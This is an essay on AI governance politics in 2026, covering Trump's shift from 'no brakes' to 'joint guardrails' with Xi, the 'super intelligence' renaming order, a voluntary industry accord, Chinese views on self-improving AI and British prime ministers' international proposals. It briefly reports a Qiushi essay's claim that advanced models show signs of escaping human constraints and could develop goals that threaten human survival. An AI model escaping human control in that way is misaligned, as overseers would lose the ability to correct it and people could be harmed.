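On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). This reasoning is consistent with the race model, in which a leader who is ahead has more to lose by stopping completely than one who is behind. It would be much weaker if Trump had thought loss of control was likely.

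### A new name and a voluntary accord

Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump preferred. On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to use the term in official documents. Regulators had 60 days to define it, as part of an effort to bring the states' separate AI rules under federal control (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)).

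The change could easily cause confusion. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, but in official American usage a chatbot that suggests recipes could now count as "super intelligence". A politician who hears a call to ban superintelligence may now think the speaker wants to ban all AI, which would make the proposal sound absurd.

On the same day, the White House announced the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, a voluntary agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The leaders of six companies signed it, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). It relies on voluntary safeguards, tests run by the companies and third-party reviews, and adds no federal requirements.

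The accord let Trump point to safeguards without having regulated anyone, and it let the companies avoid another surprise like the June letter. Amodei got outside review, which was part of what he had asked for, but not a rule binding every company. The lack of such a rule is a serious gap by his own argument about a race to the bottom.

Even so, the accord is evidence that the September warnings had more effect than Trump's replies suggested. It came 17 days after the essay, and its signers included companies that had asked for restraint. But officials had been planning guardrails for months, so a similar agreement might have come anyway.

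### What did Qiushi warn about?

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI globally. The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival.

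Western researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI keeps improving itself, and gets better at doing so, until it far exceeds human intelligence. The Chinese phrase in the essay is less precise. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take it to mean only an "intelligence burst". On that reading, the journal may have been worried about AI's rapid progress in general rather than a runaway process, though the reference to human survival is alarming either way.

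*Qiushi* carries more weight than a newspaper commentary or a scientist's speech because the Party uses it to explain its thinking to its own officials. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It was not an order from Xi, and at most it shows that senior editors considered the danger a respectable subject for officials to discuss.

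The issue came out three days before Xi was to meet Trump, but *Qiushi* appears on the 1st and 16th of each month, so the date alone doesn't show that the warning about global governance was timed for the meeting. If it was, the aim could have been to present China as the responsible power or to prepare officials for an agreement.

Chinese readers had also seen the American warnings. In September Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on the Anthropic researchers under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning" from an American researcher. Cowhig (2026) translated it in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. According to the report, the researchers did not consider the threat imminent, but the technology was advancing faster than expected. Readers could take this as a warning about AI or as bad news about an American company. Nobody has shown that such reports influenced the *Qiushi*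 essay.

### Do Western warnings work in China?

jacquesthibs wrote about the *Qiushi* essay as a follow-up to an earlier post, whose title argues that "the Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China". One possible reason concerns what people expect AI to become. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, but not yet in superintelligence. A warning that a machine will outwit everyone makes little sense to someone who expects a very capable assistant.

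When Chinese company leaders talk about AI that improves itself, they often describe it as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Western researchers fear the process that self-training would begin, but an advocate who warns Zhipu that its model might learn to train itself would be describing what the company already plans to do.

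Other Chinese writers think AI is less powerful than its promoters claim. In the policy journal Cultural Aspect, Jiang Yuhao responded to Trump's "super intelligence" order by arguing that heavy spending on AI had brought few gains outside the technology industry. Jiang also thought current models could handle only explicit, repetitive knowledge. Someone who accepts these claims will probably find a warning about loss of control unconvincing, whoever delivers it.

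The *Qiushi* essay is still evidence against the claim that Western warnings don't transfer to China at all. It used an idea developed by Western researchers and appeared in one of the Party's most authoritative publications. jacquesthibs concedes that opinion can shift quickly. Western ideas about AI risk may transfer more easily than Western methods of persuasion. ControlAI could show British parliamentarians a poll of their voters, but Chinese officials don't face competitive elections. A warning that AI could escape human control might appeal more to a party that wants to stay in charge, though no experiment appears to have tested this.

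American politicians also rely on beliefs about China to decide whether restraint is possible. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson often heard this from people who had just admitted that they were not experts on China. The claim that China won't slow down is factual, and advocates can gather evidence about it. It may be wrong if *Qiushi* was preparing officials for an agreement, but it may be right if the journal was only trying to make China look responsible.

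### From "no brakes" to "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. He also said that superintelligence "may be too super". Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting gave little further detail.

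Eight weeks earlier, Trump had rejected both a slowdown and cooperation, so his public position had changed a good deal. There is much less evidence that his actions changed. The point about military decisions also built on a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Several things could explain the change. The dialogue agreed in September was due to meet by November, so officials had a reason to have something ready. Xi may have persuaded Trump in person, or Trump may have wanted to please his host. Trump had also heard two more months of warnings.

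Trump's political situation had also changed. The Democrats had won the midterm elections, and AI shares had fallen sharply, partly because investors feared the result would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters. If Trump had called the danger a hoax to protect share prices, the fall could have made him even keener to reassure investors, or less eager to claim credit for the boom. Either response would fit that motive, so the November remarks can't confirm it.

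It is also unclear what Trump meant by "too super", because he was by then using "super intelligence" for all AI. He may have accepted that a machine could become too powerful for anyone to control, or he may just have been joking about the name. Published rules, with a way to check that both sides follow them, would be stronger evidence of what he believes than either remark.

### Two British prime ministers and a familiar remedy

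The British government had made a similar change in 2023. In March, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published what it called a "pro-innovation" white paper, which proposed no new AI regulator. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety.

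In October 2023, shortly before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and promised not to rush into regulation. At the summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks along with the European Union. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, but Sunak left office in July 2024 without passing a law on such models.

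The company heads may have persuaded Sunak in May, but the timing is weak evidence that they did. ChatGPT had made AI famous the previous winter, and thousands of people had signed an open letter in March calling for a pause, so he may have invited the company heads because he was already worried. He also saw an opportunity, and said in June he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain was looking for a role outside the European Union, and the Conservatives were far behind in the polls. Technical warnings and national ambition supported the same policy, so his decisions can't show which mattered more.

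On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham of the Labour Party called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

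Burnham made loss of control his main theme, whereas Sunak had treated it as a remote possibility. Burnham spoke about humanity's control rather than his own, so the argument is mostly analytic. The agreement's planned name may have some personal appeal to him, though, since he used to be mayor of Greater Manchester.

AI had become far more capable since 2023, which may be enough to explain the stronger language. But Burnham also had a G20 presidency to prepare for, and Trump's remark about joint guardrails ten days earlier had made an international agreement look slightly less unlikely. More than a hundred members of British legislatures had backed ControlAI's campaign, and in September a parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

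Sunak and Burnham led opposing parties and responded to very different AI systems. Yet both proposed an international agreement and a new domestic body, and put off domestic legislation. Britain's position may explain this more than the arguments they heard. Britain depends heavily on American companies for advanced AI, so a British law could do little to slow development abroad and might discourage investment at home. A summit carries less risk and gives the prime minister a leading role.

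Burnham's compact would commit governments to more than the Bletchley declaration did if it required them to disclose incidents and accept independent checks. Governments would then have to give something up to sign, so their signatures would be better evidence that the warnings had persuaded them.
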